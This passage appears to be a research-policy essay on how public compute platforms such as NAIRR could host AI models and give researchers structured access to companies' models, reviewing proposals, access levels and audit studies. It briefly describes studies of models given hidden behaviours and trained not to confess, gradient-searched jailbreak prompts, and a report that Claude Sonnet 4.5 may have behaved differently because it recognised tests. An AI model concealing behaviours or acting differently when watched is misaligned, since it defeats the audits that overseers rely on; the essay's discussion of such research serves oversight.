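# Sharing large AI models and giving researchers structured access to companies' models through public compute platforms

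## Public compute platforms, hosted models and structured access

A public compute platform gives researchers computing facilities, or credits for computing, that a government pays for or coordinates. The idea is older than the current interest in AI. Governments bought many of the first supercomputers, and national laboratories used them for weapons and climate simulations. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes how governments have since started new programs for AI or turned existing ones towards it.

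The US program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners, and reports that more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students have used it. In September 2026, NSF established an operations center to coordinate the providers and run the national portal. According to Bruch (2026), the award for the center is $35 million over five years, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the work.

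Public compute platforms mostly provide time on machines. Two newer questions are whether they can also host large AI models for many users to share, and whether they can give selected researchers controlled access to models that companies keep private. The answers depend on what a model is and what it takes to run one.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, which sets the weights, the model makes predictions on example data and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training, the first and most computationally intensive stage, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many calculations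 at once. Later stages adjust the same weights with less computing. One of these, fine-tuning, continues training on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images. The result is a file, and anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model and change it.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training. The difficulty is memory, because the GPUs have to hold the weights while the model runs. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, but a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Meta therefore split the model across 16 GPUs in two machines, with each machine running different layers of the network (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

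Models have since grown much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model whose weights became available for download in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology site IT Home, gives the file size as about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, and points out that being able to download a model does not mean being able to run it. By the same arithmetic as for Llama, the full version needs 70 H100s to hold the weights and the compressed version needs 18, not counting the memory needed for users' requests.

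Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that reduces calculation but saves little memory. A small routing component picks a few sub-networks, called "experts", for each token (a word or piece of a word), so each step uses only about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. The next token may need different experts, so all of them must be kept available. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) shows that, over successive releases, total model size has grown while the share of weights used per token has fallen. More efficient designs will probably not let laboratories run the largest models on their own servers soon.

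### Machine time and loaded models

The UK's AI Research Resource is an example of the traditional grant. The OECD's entry on it, *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), lists three routes, with allocations measured in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour). First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months, small companies up to 20,000 in the same period, and larger research partnerships between 50,000 and 150,000 over six months. Recipients get a share of a machine and bring their own software, data and, if the project needs one, model.

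A grant of GPU-hours works well for training a small model or running a simulation, but less well for using a very large model. Keeping a model the size of Llama 3 405B loaded on sixteen GPUs uses 384 GPU-hours a day, so a first-time user would exhaust the whole grant in 26 days, even without sending the model any questions. The UK machines have different chips, so this figure is only indicative. The user would also have to install the model, split it across machines and keep it running.

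With a hosted model, the operator does that work once. The model stays loaded on a shared machine, and users' programs send it inputs and collect its outputs through an application programming interface (API). Users never receive the weights. Grants are then naturally measured in requests or credits rather than hours on a machine. The two kinds of grant already overlap a little. Microsoft contributed $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud to the NAIRR pilot, which researchers could spend on computing or on OpenAI's models.

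Researchers who rely on a hosted model give up some control over which version they are using. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) tested whether models can stand in for survey respondents. It used one proprietary model, whose developer keeps the weights private, and one open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, partly because open weights "can be pinned and rerun indefinitely", whereas a company may change a hosted commercial model. The study accessed both models through hosted services, so pinning the open-weight model remained possible but was not part of the study. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that other scientists can only reproduce work on a proprietary model if the old version stays available after its successor is released. A public host can promise this for an open-weight model by keeping the file, but only the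 developer can promise it for a proprietary model.

### Structured access

Much of the thinking about controlled use of private models goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Structured access is a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which a developer builds by technical and often bureaucratic means. It aims to prevent the user from doing harm with the system, deliberately or not, and from getting around the developer's limits by modifying or reproducing the system.

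Two sets of controls serve these aims. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, such as a filter on outputs, and others are procedural, such as vetting applicants or capping the number of requests. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls, since a filter does little if the user can retrain the model to ignore it. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web page or an API. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. It could also watch for violations and block offenders.

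The argument for this approach starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing only part of the information rarely separates good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. Users who found a substitute for the code had the full chatbot, while other users could not generate text with it at all. Letting people use the tool on somebody else's machine avoids this problem, and the owner can withdraw access later, which is impossible once copies are in circulation. Shevlane therefore thought structured access was much easier to achieve in the cloud than on users' own hardware.

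One objection is that this lets developers decide who may study the products they sell. Shevlane replied that governments could set minimum levels of access for outside researchers, or that a central hub could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide what each researcher may do with them. A public compute platform could serve as such a hub, and in 2022 GovAI's *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* proposed a similar role for NAIRR.

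### From black-box to white-box access

Structured access can be shallow or deep. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out a range of access levels that most later work follows. One of its examples, sycophancy, or pandering to the user's opinions, helps show what each level adds. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals.

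With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to test whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently, by asking the same question many times in each voice and comparing the replies. The test could demonstrate a difference, but failing to find one would show little, because nobody can try every question.

Grey-box access adds limited internal information, commonly the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. With these probabilities, the researcher could see whether the user's politics shifts the odds of a given answer, even if the shift is too small to show up in a handful of replies. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that probabilities let evaluators estimate a model's behaviour directly instead of sampling it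 repeatedly. They also warn that these probabilities can reveal details of the model's design.

Casper and colleagues call the next step "de facto white-box" access. The researcher can run any analysis on the model's internals but cannot copy the weights. For the sycophancy question, this means recording the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output, and training a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do it, that is better evidence against this sort of sycophancy than any number of innocent replies. (Success would be harder to read. A model may register a user's politics without acting on it.)

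Full white-box access includes the weights. In Casper and colleagues' table of techniques and access levels, the only thing it adds to the previous level is copying the model. That matters a lot for some purposes. A researcher with a copy can rerun the whole sycophancy study on exactly the same model in five years without anyone's permission. But for most other experiments, a good enough interface to somebody else's copy would do, which is why the range of access levels matters for public platforms.

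Papers define "white-box" and "grey-box" access differently, especially when classifying fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues' table includes fine-tuning only at de facto white-box access and above. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for fine-tuning in which the evaluator also defines what the training rewards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with training data and source code. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator with grey-box access has logs and prompts but no model internals. Two agreements for "grey-box access" could therefore have almost nothing in common. It is safer to name the operations, as Bucknall and Trager do in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They list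 sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them, and treat information about how the developer made the model as a separate item.

### Three arrangements

A public platform can give researchers access to a loaded model in three ways. They differ in who has custody of the weights, which affects much else about the arrangement. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though a contract can change it.

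| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the queries | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform hosts an open-weight model | The platform, and anyone else who downloads them | The platform's operator | The operator, but only to its own copy |
| The platform pays for, or forwards requests to, a company's servers | The company | The company, and also the platform if requests pass through it | The company; the platform can stop paying or forwarding |
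| A company's weights run on a public machine | The machine's operator has the file, on the company's terms | The operator; the company only if the contract says so | The operator; the company as far as its contract or encryption keys allow |

A platform has the most freedom when it hosts an open-weight model. As long as it respects the license, it can expose the model's internals without negotiating with the developer. The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does this for researchers who want to examine and alter a model's internal computations. The half of Shevlane's scheme that guards against reproduction is unnecessary here, because anyone can download the model. A banned user loses access to the platform's hardware but may still run the model elsewhere. The remaining controls mainly protect other users and the shared hardware.

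Sending researchers to a company's servers is close to what Shevlane had in mind, and it is the easiest arrangement to set up. During the NAIRR pilot, Anthropic pledged API access to its Claude model for 10 researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. A platform that only passes on credits can see little of what researchers do. If it forwarded their requests through its own systems, it could keep records and apply its own rules. Either way, the company decides how deep the access goes. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outsiders' access to the most advanced models is often black-box only and depends on the developer's discretion.

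The researcher's own university may also need to approve the use of an award. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a scientific team at one US university that won a 25-seat workspace from an AI provider and asked the university, as its policy required, whether the team could use it. Eighteen days later, the only response was an automatic ticket. This is a single case, reported by the researcher who made the request, but it shows that winning a free award is separate from getting permission to use it.

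Running a company's weights on a public machine, as OpenAI does at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is the least common of the three arrangements. It appeals to the machine's operator because sensitive queries never have to leave its own systems. To researchers it may feel like any other hosted model, since they send requests and receive answers while the weights stay where they are. But the weights are on hardware that the company doesn't control, which brings back the problems Shevlane saw in local deployment. The company can't directly see how people use the model and has no sure way to take it back. Confidential computing, a form of hardware protection meant to stop a machine's operator from reading the data and code it processes, might restore some of that control.

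### What kinds of evidence there are

Policy papers such as GovAI's give reasons for building a service but no measurements of one. Studies of researchers' needs give better evidence of demand, but existing access has shaped what those researchers do. Bucknall and Trager found that some had dropped whole lines of work because they lacked access to suitable models, so counting the methods in published papers will understate what researchers would try if they had that access.

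Experiments can measure how quickly a shared model responds, or whether an attacker can recover part of its design, but the results apply to the particular model, machines and level of attacker skill tested, all of which change quickly. Records of services in operation cover real users, but contain only what the operator chose to count. Lavinda examined ten current programs that offer academics AI models or computing and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. Case reports on single installations tend to come from the organizations that signed the deal.

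Published rules and terms are the easiest evidence to check, and they record what is supposed to happen. In eight or nine of Lavinda's ten programs, depending on which of two AI-assisted readings is used, the public terms did not establish a clear way for researchers to use an award without further action by their institution. A speed test would not reveal this. A platform could serve a model to hundreds of people at once in a trial, and the model could still be idle a year later because university offices had not approved its use.

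## The argument for offering models as well as computing time

In April 2022, while a government task force was still planning NAIRR, Markus Anderljung, Lennart Heim and Toby Shevlane argued that academics would need it to offer access to large models that others had already trained, as well as computing time and data. They published their proposal with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit then based in Oxford. They had no trial of such a service to report and reasoned from trends in the field, so their argument depends on whether they read those trends correctly.

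### The premises

Training a leading model had become too expensive for universities. The computing used to train such models had doubled about every six months since 2012. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane cited estimates of $4.6 million for training OpenAI's GPT-3, $9.2 million for DeepMind's Gopher a year later, and $9 million to $17 million for Google's then-new PaLM.

Studying a model that somebody has already trained is much cheaper than training one. They calculate that the $4.6 million for training GPT-3 would have paid for the finished model to write 56 billion words, 14 times as many as the English Wikipedia contains. Using a model through an API also spares researchers the engineering work of running it, which many academic groups don't have the staff or machines to do.

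The most contestable premise was a forecast that companies would become less willing to let people download their best models, because a company that keeps the weights can charge for use and watch for misuse. The three gave GPT-3 as their main example. By March 2021 OpenAI's API for it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, mostly for businesses, and dozens of research papers had used it. They conceded that the field was still far from depending on models of this kind.

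GovAI also thought academics were the right people to scrutinize large models. It argued that many academics care more about understanding how a system works than about building an impressive one, and that people who turn down industry salaries are probably more wary of companies' profit motives. This is plausible, but GovAI offered no data for it.

A platform that hosts models for many users makes sense if models cost a lot to train, cost little to study and are hard to run. Adding companies' private models to the platform makes sense only if companies also keep important models to themselves and researchers need those particular models.

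### One API for platform-hosted and company-hosted models

GovAI recommended that NAIRR build the infrastructure for research through an API, with protections against misuse, and let researchers spend their computing allocations on models they reach through an API. It also recommended that NAIRR look for ways to persuade companies, academics and government agencies to offer their models.

In the accompanying sketch, researchers send all their requests through one interface. Some requests go to models on NAIRR's own machines and others to models that their developers host, since many developers would want to keep control. Both kinds of request count against the researcher's allocation. The interface would support fine-tuning, work on a model's internals and comparison of several models' outputs. Researchers would have to apply separately to use the riskier models.

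A shared interface would make it easy to run one experiment on several models, but it can't provide access that a model's host refuses. If a company returns only text, a researcher who wants activations has to get them from the platform's models instead. The sketch leaves open whether NAIRR would press companies for more access or pass on whatever they offered.

Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane suggested starting with models that academics had trained on NAIRR's computers. Academics would be more willing than companies to share, and hosting would let them share models without publishing weights that others might misuse. Once that worked, NAIRR could approach industry and the rest of government.

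### What a study costs

To show how cheap this research could be, they estimated the cost of the queries in a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. They assumed 10,000 prompts and 10,000 replies of about 20 tokens each, which they thought was probably more than the study had used. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, those 400,000 tokens would cost $24. They used $100 as a safe upper limit.

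About 4,700 students a year were completing AI doctorates at US universities. If each stayed four years, roughly 19,000 were enrolled at any time. Giving each of them $500, enough for five of these $100 studies, would cost $9.5 million, about as much as training Gopher once.

The number of students is the least certain input. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the final plan for NAIRR, gives only 442 new AI doctorates in all of North America in 2020. That count is narrower because it comes from a survey of computing departments and covers only graduates whose specialty was known. With it, the same calculation gives a total of under $900,000. The original estimate may therefore be far too high, which would strengthen the argument.

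The prices date from 2022, when the model cost $60 per million tokens, and other models have long since surpassed it. The study uses 400,000 tokens, so it costs 0.4 times a provider's price per million. At a hypothetical $10 per million, it would cost $4.

The length of the replies may now matter more than the price per token. Twenty tokens is about 15 words, whereas many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user pays for it. With replies of 2,000 tokens, the same 10,000 questions would use 20.2 million tokens and cost $1,212 at the 2022 price or $202 at the hypothetical one. Most research budgets could still cover that. The bias study is a poor guide to the cost of a study in which models work as agents for hours at a time, which could be far higher.

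If a study costs so little, a researcher could pay for it from an ordinary grant, so it is fair to ask why a government should build anything. Heim and Anderljung (2022) raised a version of this question in *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to a UK government inquiry, when they asked whether researchers would do better with money to spend as they saw fit than with computing. In favor of computing, they pointed out that university purchasing rules can make computing hard to buy and that a national fund could negotiate lower prices.

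Those reasons apply to any kind of computing. The better reason for offering models in particular is that researchers can't buy some forms of access. They can use grant money to buy answers from a commercial API, but not access to a private model's activations if the company doesn't offer it. So the $24 example is a good argument that studying models is affordable, but a weaker one for a public platform.

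### Evidence of a compute divide

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) supplied some of the data missing from the 2022 proposal. It examined 650 notable models and counted a model as large if the computing used to train it was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of industry researchers produced about 81% in 2022. Companies working alone produced 16 of that year's 23 models with more than a billion parameters, and academic institutions working alone produced one.

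This is good evidence for the premise about training, but weaker evidence that academics are missing something they want. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic research is more varied than industry's and often doesn't need much computing, so part of the decline may reflect choice.

They also examined openness in a random sample of 565 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 94 presented a new model, and 69 of the 94 came with code. Papers with more industry authors were less likely to release code. The fitted statistical model implies a release rate of about 81% for all-academic teams and 49% for all-industry teams. With only 94 papers, the estimate is imprecise. Holding the academic rate fixed, the published standard error gives a 95% range for industry of roughly 19% to 80%, so the true difference could be very large or almost nothing. The sample also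 includes no papers after 2021, and it doesn't show whether companies shared their models, since a company can release training code without releasing the model's weights.

Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that outsiders will have less chance to examine influential models, and that structured access for researchers could help. Early programs, such as those for GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B, had no common rules. Nobody had settled which limits protect a company's property without ruining the research, or how to keep access from going mainly to researchers who are already well connected. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend a standard protocol and suggest that NAIRR might be particularly well placed to set it.

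The suggestion takes up a single sentence, with no explanation of why companies would follow a standard that NAIRR wrote. It also isn't independent support for the 2022 proposal, since Heim is an author of both. The data on who trains large models are a more valuable contribution than the suggestion.

### What the Task Force adopted

Congress had asked the NAIRR Task Force for a plan covering computing, data, training and user support. The Task Force's interim report, published a month after the proposal in May 2022, left some room for it. The report described three levels of software. Experts would assemble their own virtual machines at the lowest level, and most AI researchers would use standard packages at the middle one. The highest level would offer APIs to services from NAIRR or affiliated organizations, such as language processing or reading text from images. But the next recommendation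 was that NAIRR should not house finished applications or compete with commercial vendors to supply them. Services that users built for AI research could still become permanent.

In June, Heim and Anderljung (2022) told the Task Force in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* that an API for large trained models belonged in the highest of these levels. They repeated the three recommendations almost word for word.

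The final report, released in January 2023, did not adopt the idea. The NAIRR Task Force had received the suggestion, since it lists GovAI among the organizations that responded to the interim report. The section on software no longer includes the three levels and instead covers open-source packages and a standard environment for running them. The plan does not set out a shared API for trained models.

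Two smaller provisions come closest. One is a "data commons" where users could share data, code and models, which is more like a library of files than a hosting service. The other would let companies contribute tools, data, models or computing in exchange for using NAIRR's resources. The plan doesn't explain how researchers would work with a contributed model if the company wanted to keep the weights private.

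GovAI proposed that NAIRR host models that were too risky to publish. The NAIRR Task Force's final report instead recommended open source as the principle for products developed with federal money. It made exceptions for small businesses and protected data, but not for models that people could misuse.

The Task Force budgeted $2.6 billion over six years and described what this would buy mainly in terms of machine time. At first, 50,000 researchers and students could each have 1,000 hours on a server with four GPUs. Alternatively, NAIRR could serve half as many people and use the remaining hours to let up to 40 teams a year work on problems on the scale of GPT-3, so each team's project would use the hours of 625 people. GPT-3 was already almost three years old when the report came out. The Task Force's numbers support the view that public computing time alone would not get many academics close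 to the most advanced models.

In practice, the pilot that opened in 2024 went further than the plan, since companies contributed credits that researchers could spend on their models.

### Open-weight models

The forecast that researchers would come to depend on companies' APIs has held up worst since 2022. Companies have kept releasing model weights, including those of Meta's Llama 3 405B and Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers can study either model without asking its developer for access to a private system.

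Besiroglu and colleagues counted NeurIPS papers that studied BERT, a language model whose weights Google released in 2018. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65 papers, or about 3% of the conference. This was an early sign that academics were turning to models that companies had trained, as the proposal predicted, although BERT was one they could download. Companies have reasons to keep releasing models. Outsiders find faults and improvements for free, new employees arrive knowing the company's tools, and a free model can help sell related products.

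Researchers still need hosting, and the argument for that half of the proposal has, if anything, become stronger as open-weight models have grown. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory just to run. Heim and Anderljung pointed out that a suitable Nvidia machine cost more than $199,000 at release. Kimi is about 16 times larger than BLOOM.

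The half of the argument about private models now depends on the gap between the best open-weight models and the best proprietary ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outsiders often get only black-box access to the most advanced models, so the forecast has held up for those models. How much the gap matters depends on the research. An open model is probably good enough for studying how language models store facts, but researchers who want to know whether the newest capabilities bring new dangers need the newest model, even if open models are only slightly behind.

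Some research would need private models even if open models were equally capable. Suppose a hospital uses a company's model to summarize patients' records, and a researcher suspects that the summaries leave out more for some groups of patients than for others. The researcher would have to test the company's model, because even an equally good open model would have been trained differently and might have different faults. The 2022 proposal was mainly concerned with this kind of scrutiny, where open-weight models are least able to substitute for private ones.

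### Companies' reasons to take part

Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane expected obtaining models to be the hardest part of their plan, especially from private companies. A company that gives researchers access to its models takes on extra work and some risk of exposing its secrets, and the researchers may publish findings that embarrass it.

Their main answer was that the public is more likely to trust a company's claims about safety or fairness if outsiders have checked them. GovAI cited as precedents the APIs that Facebook and Twitter had recently opened to researchers, although these gave access to data about the platforms' users, not to a language model. But this benefit appeals most to companies that expect their models to pass. A company that suspects a problem has a good reason to stay out, and its model may be the one that most needs examining. Besiroglu and colleagues similarly argue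 that a laboratory may not want to publish its own research on its models' limitations if doing so would reveal intellectual property or hurt its market position.

NAIRR could also pay companies for access. This is easy for ordinary API access, which companies already sell. Deeper access has no obvious market price, and the proposal doesn't suggest one. NAIRR could maintain strong cybersecurity to ease fears about theft, but that wouldn't reassure a company that mainly worries about what researchers might find.

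The government has more leverage when it controls something the developer needs. GovAI suggested that NAIRR could expect models trained on its computers to be available through the API, and could offer agencies computing or data in exchange for access to their models. Access could be compulsory for high-stakes government models. In the UK submission, Heim and Anderljung gave the example of systems that public bodies use to identify suspected tax fraud.

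These measures would probably work, but they would miss most of the large models that concern people worried about the compute divide. Companies train most large models on computers that they own or rent, so a condition on the use of NAIRR's machines doesn't affect them. The NAIRR Task Force's idea of trading resources for contributed models has the same weakness, because computing time might attract a university or a start-up but is of little use to a company with plenty of its own. The Task Force also mentioned help with recruitment and the chance to learn from users' research, which may matter more to a large developer.

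## What kinds of access researchers need

Anyone who offers researchers a model has to decide what the interface will let them do. GovAI's 2022 sketch included fine-tuning and work on a model's internals, but had no figures on how many researchers needed either. Bucknall and Trager looked for evidence in 2023 by reviewing published papers and interviewing researchers.

### What researchers used and asked for

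The review covered 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and early April 2023. Thirty came from five organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 36 cited those thirty. For each paper, the review recorded which model the researchers studied, how they accessed it and what they did with it.

Company researchers mostly studied models their own organization had built (26 of 37 papers). Of the 18 academic papers, ten used open models, five used an API and one used an in-house model. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behavior, relied on an API alone. Neither did any of the 19 papers on alignment, which tries to make models behave as people intend. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety relied on an API alone.

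The limits of the APIs at the time probably explain much of this. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning a model, and interpretability papers often involved reading or changing a model's internals. In August 2023, OpenAI was the only one of the three companies that offered fine-tuning as standard, and only for its older GPT-3 models. None of the three let users see a model's internals.

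The search started from five organizations' papers, so it probably exaggerates how much research happens in-house. There were also only 12 interviews, but they give details of projects that people gave up. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access often decided whether they did a project. One wanted to compare ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning based on human ratings, but dropped the idea because the API offered only ordinary fine-tuning.

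Another researcher wanted to know how models keep track of variables, such as when a user says that X stands for sunflowers and Y for something else, then carries on talking about X and Y. GPT-4 did this easily, but nobody outside OpenAI could examine its internals. The open models that the researcher could examine did the task poorly, so there was little point in looking for the mechanism in them.

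Eight interviewees complained that companies said too little about their models. One suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only a small part of the model and designed a comparison with another model around that guess. Bucknall and Trager also cite an author who attributed a model's odd behavior to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had received no such training.

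They recommended that companies build a "research API" with five features beyond ordinary prompting: better information about the model, token probabilities with a choice of sampling methods, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models that differ in size or training. They left out access to internals because it was sensitive and the methods that used it were immature. The API would therefore have helped least in the field that needed the deepest access. This was a reasonable compromise for a company's private model, but a public platform that hosts open-weight models has no secret weights to protect, so it has no reason to exclude access to internals.

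### Interpretability research on small models

NDIF, the public service that gives access to hosted models' internals, is based on the idea that interpretability researchers would study larger models if they could. To support this idea, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 papers in *NNsight and NDIF*. They selected these from the 411 works cited in a recent survey of the field, excluding those published before 2019, those without experiments on models, and those that studied only closed, custom-built or unusually designed models.

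For each remaining paper, they looked up the largest studied model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in which guessing gets about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more, although better open-weight models were available. In 2019–2020, the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model under study, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

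This is good evidence that the field works mostly on weak models, but it doesn't establish why, because nobody asked the researchers how they chose. Small models are quicker to work with, and using the same model as earlier papers makes results comparable. Some of the papers must also have begun before the better models came out. Using a low-scoring model doesn't always mean that a researcher lacked a big machine. Many who used weaker models could presumably have run Mistral 7B, an open-weight model released in September 2023 that scores about 60% on MMLU and fits on a single GPU.

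According to Bucknall and Trager, lack of access to large models was not holding interpretability research back in 2023, because most of the work used toy models, some with a single layer, and the methods weren't ready for anything bigger. But one researcher interviewed that year, who wanted to study variables, did need a larger model.

The scores are approximate because some older models had no published MMLU result, so the reviewers used the score of the model nearest in size. The reviewers also built NDIF and have an interest in finding a gap for it to fill, though they cautiously conclude that the gap "may also be due to engineering and infrastructural barriers". Giving researchers easy access to large models and seeing whether they switch would provide better evidence.

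### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

Auditors, by contrast, need access so they can vouch for a particular model. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't do this rigorously with prompts and replies alone, which is called black-box access. Since nobody can try every input, black-box tests tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior). A commercial system may also include filters, and an auditor who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model behaved well or a filter caught the problem. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

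White-box access lets auditors search more efficiently. Their main tool is the gradient, which measures how small changes to the model's inputs or weights would affect a chosen result. Auditors can use it to find changes to a prompt that make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of trying prompts blindly. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed models. Auditors can also alter the model's activations directly, or fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether this restores dangerous knowledge that earlier training had suppressed.

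Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that prompts written with human help are among the most effective. They argue that white-box methods find different faults, such as those triggered by prompts that look like gibberish and that no person would think to try.

One reply is that black-box tests are the best place to start. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that models with the same training data or design can behave very differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model. Black-box tests do that without exposing trade secrets, and the same test works on many companies' systems. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, in which an independent auditor compares how often the tool selects applicants of different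 sexes and races. The auditor needs the tool's decisions for this, but not its activations.

Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum and accept that some audits need more, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the papers' different emphases suggest. Their claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice is less convincing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have shown little deception in tests partly because it recognized them as tests.

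For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a particular country, and trained it further not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each version, using various tools, and had ten guesses at the behavior.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. None of the white-box tools did as well. On the versions easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One white-box tool, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

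This result counts against the assumption that deeper access leads to better audits, but it covers only one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the white-box tools available in early 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes got good evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the same access. The black-box advantage also largely disappeared on the hardest versions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results with planted behaviors can depend heavily on how the experimenters planted them, and may not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

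The best-performing tools also needed access that an ordinary chat window doesn't give, because the agent had to control the raw text that reached the model or write the first words of the model's reply. A platform could fairly easily offer both, along with enough free requests to use them well. For finding hidden behaviors, these features may currently be more useful than access to activations. Setting up the experiment required deeper access, since Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviors by fine-tuning.

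### Access, information and time

Evaluators with a good interface can still do a poor job if they lack background information or time. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat model access, information about the model and time separately in their January 2026 taxonomy, which covers outside tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give such evaluators "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues define three levels to try to make that word concrete.

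At Access Level 1, evaluators get black-box access before release. They can use versions of the model without safety training, read the model's written reasoning, and turn filters off. The company tells them basic facts, such as the model's standing instructions and which hazardous topics its training data covered. Evaluators have at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think this level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

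Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, the filters' responses and a detailed account of the company's own tests. It is meant for models much more capable than their predecessors. Level 3 adds full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with rewards the evaluator defines, a breakdown of the training data and the company's full internal test reports. Evaluators also get more than 20 business days. A company might offer Level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

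More access should help evaluators find capabilities they would otherwise miss and avoid exaggerating others. It also gives outsiders more reason to trust the results, because the company can't pick its best test run. But supervising evaluators takes staff time, and the access could expose trade secrets, let evaluators reconstruct parts of the model or delay a release. Charnock and colleagues believe that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and similar measures from other industries can probably control these risks. They reason by analogy and didn't test any of the measures on a model.

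More access of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, token probabilities save time by reducing the number of replies an evaluator has to collect. Long internal reports, however, are of little use to an evaluator who has only a week, and even complete information about the training data may not expose a backdoor that white-box methods could find.

Companies gave outside evaluators less time than even Level 1 requires. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, or to have disclosed more about training data than Level 1 requires. They also found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access. Access to safeguards was better. OpenAI and Anthropic had given government institutes in the UK and US several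 versions of their filters, with details of how they worked. These findings come from public reports, so private arrangements may have gone further.

Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 access clearly feasible for companies. The levels suit academics less well. Twenty business days is very short for a doctoral project, and most academics don't need a model before its release. Level 2 also excludes access to activations, which rules out most interpretability research.

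### The least access for common research tasks

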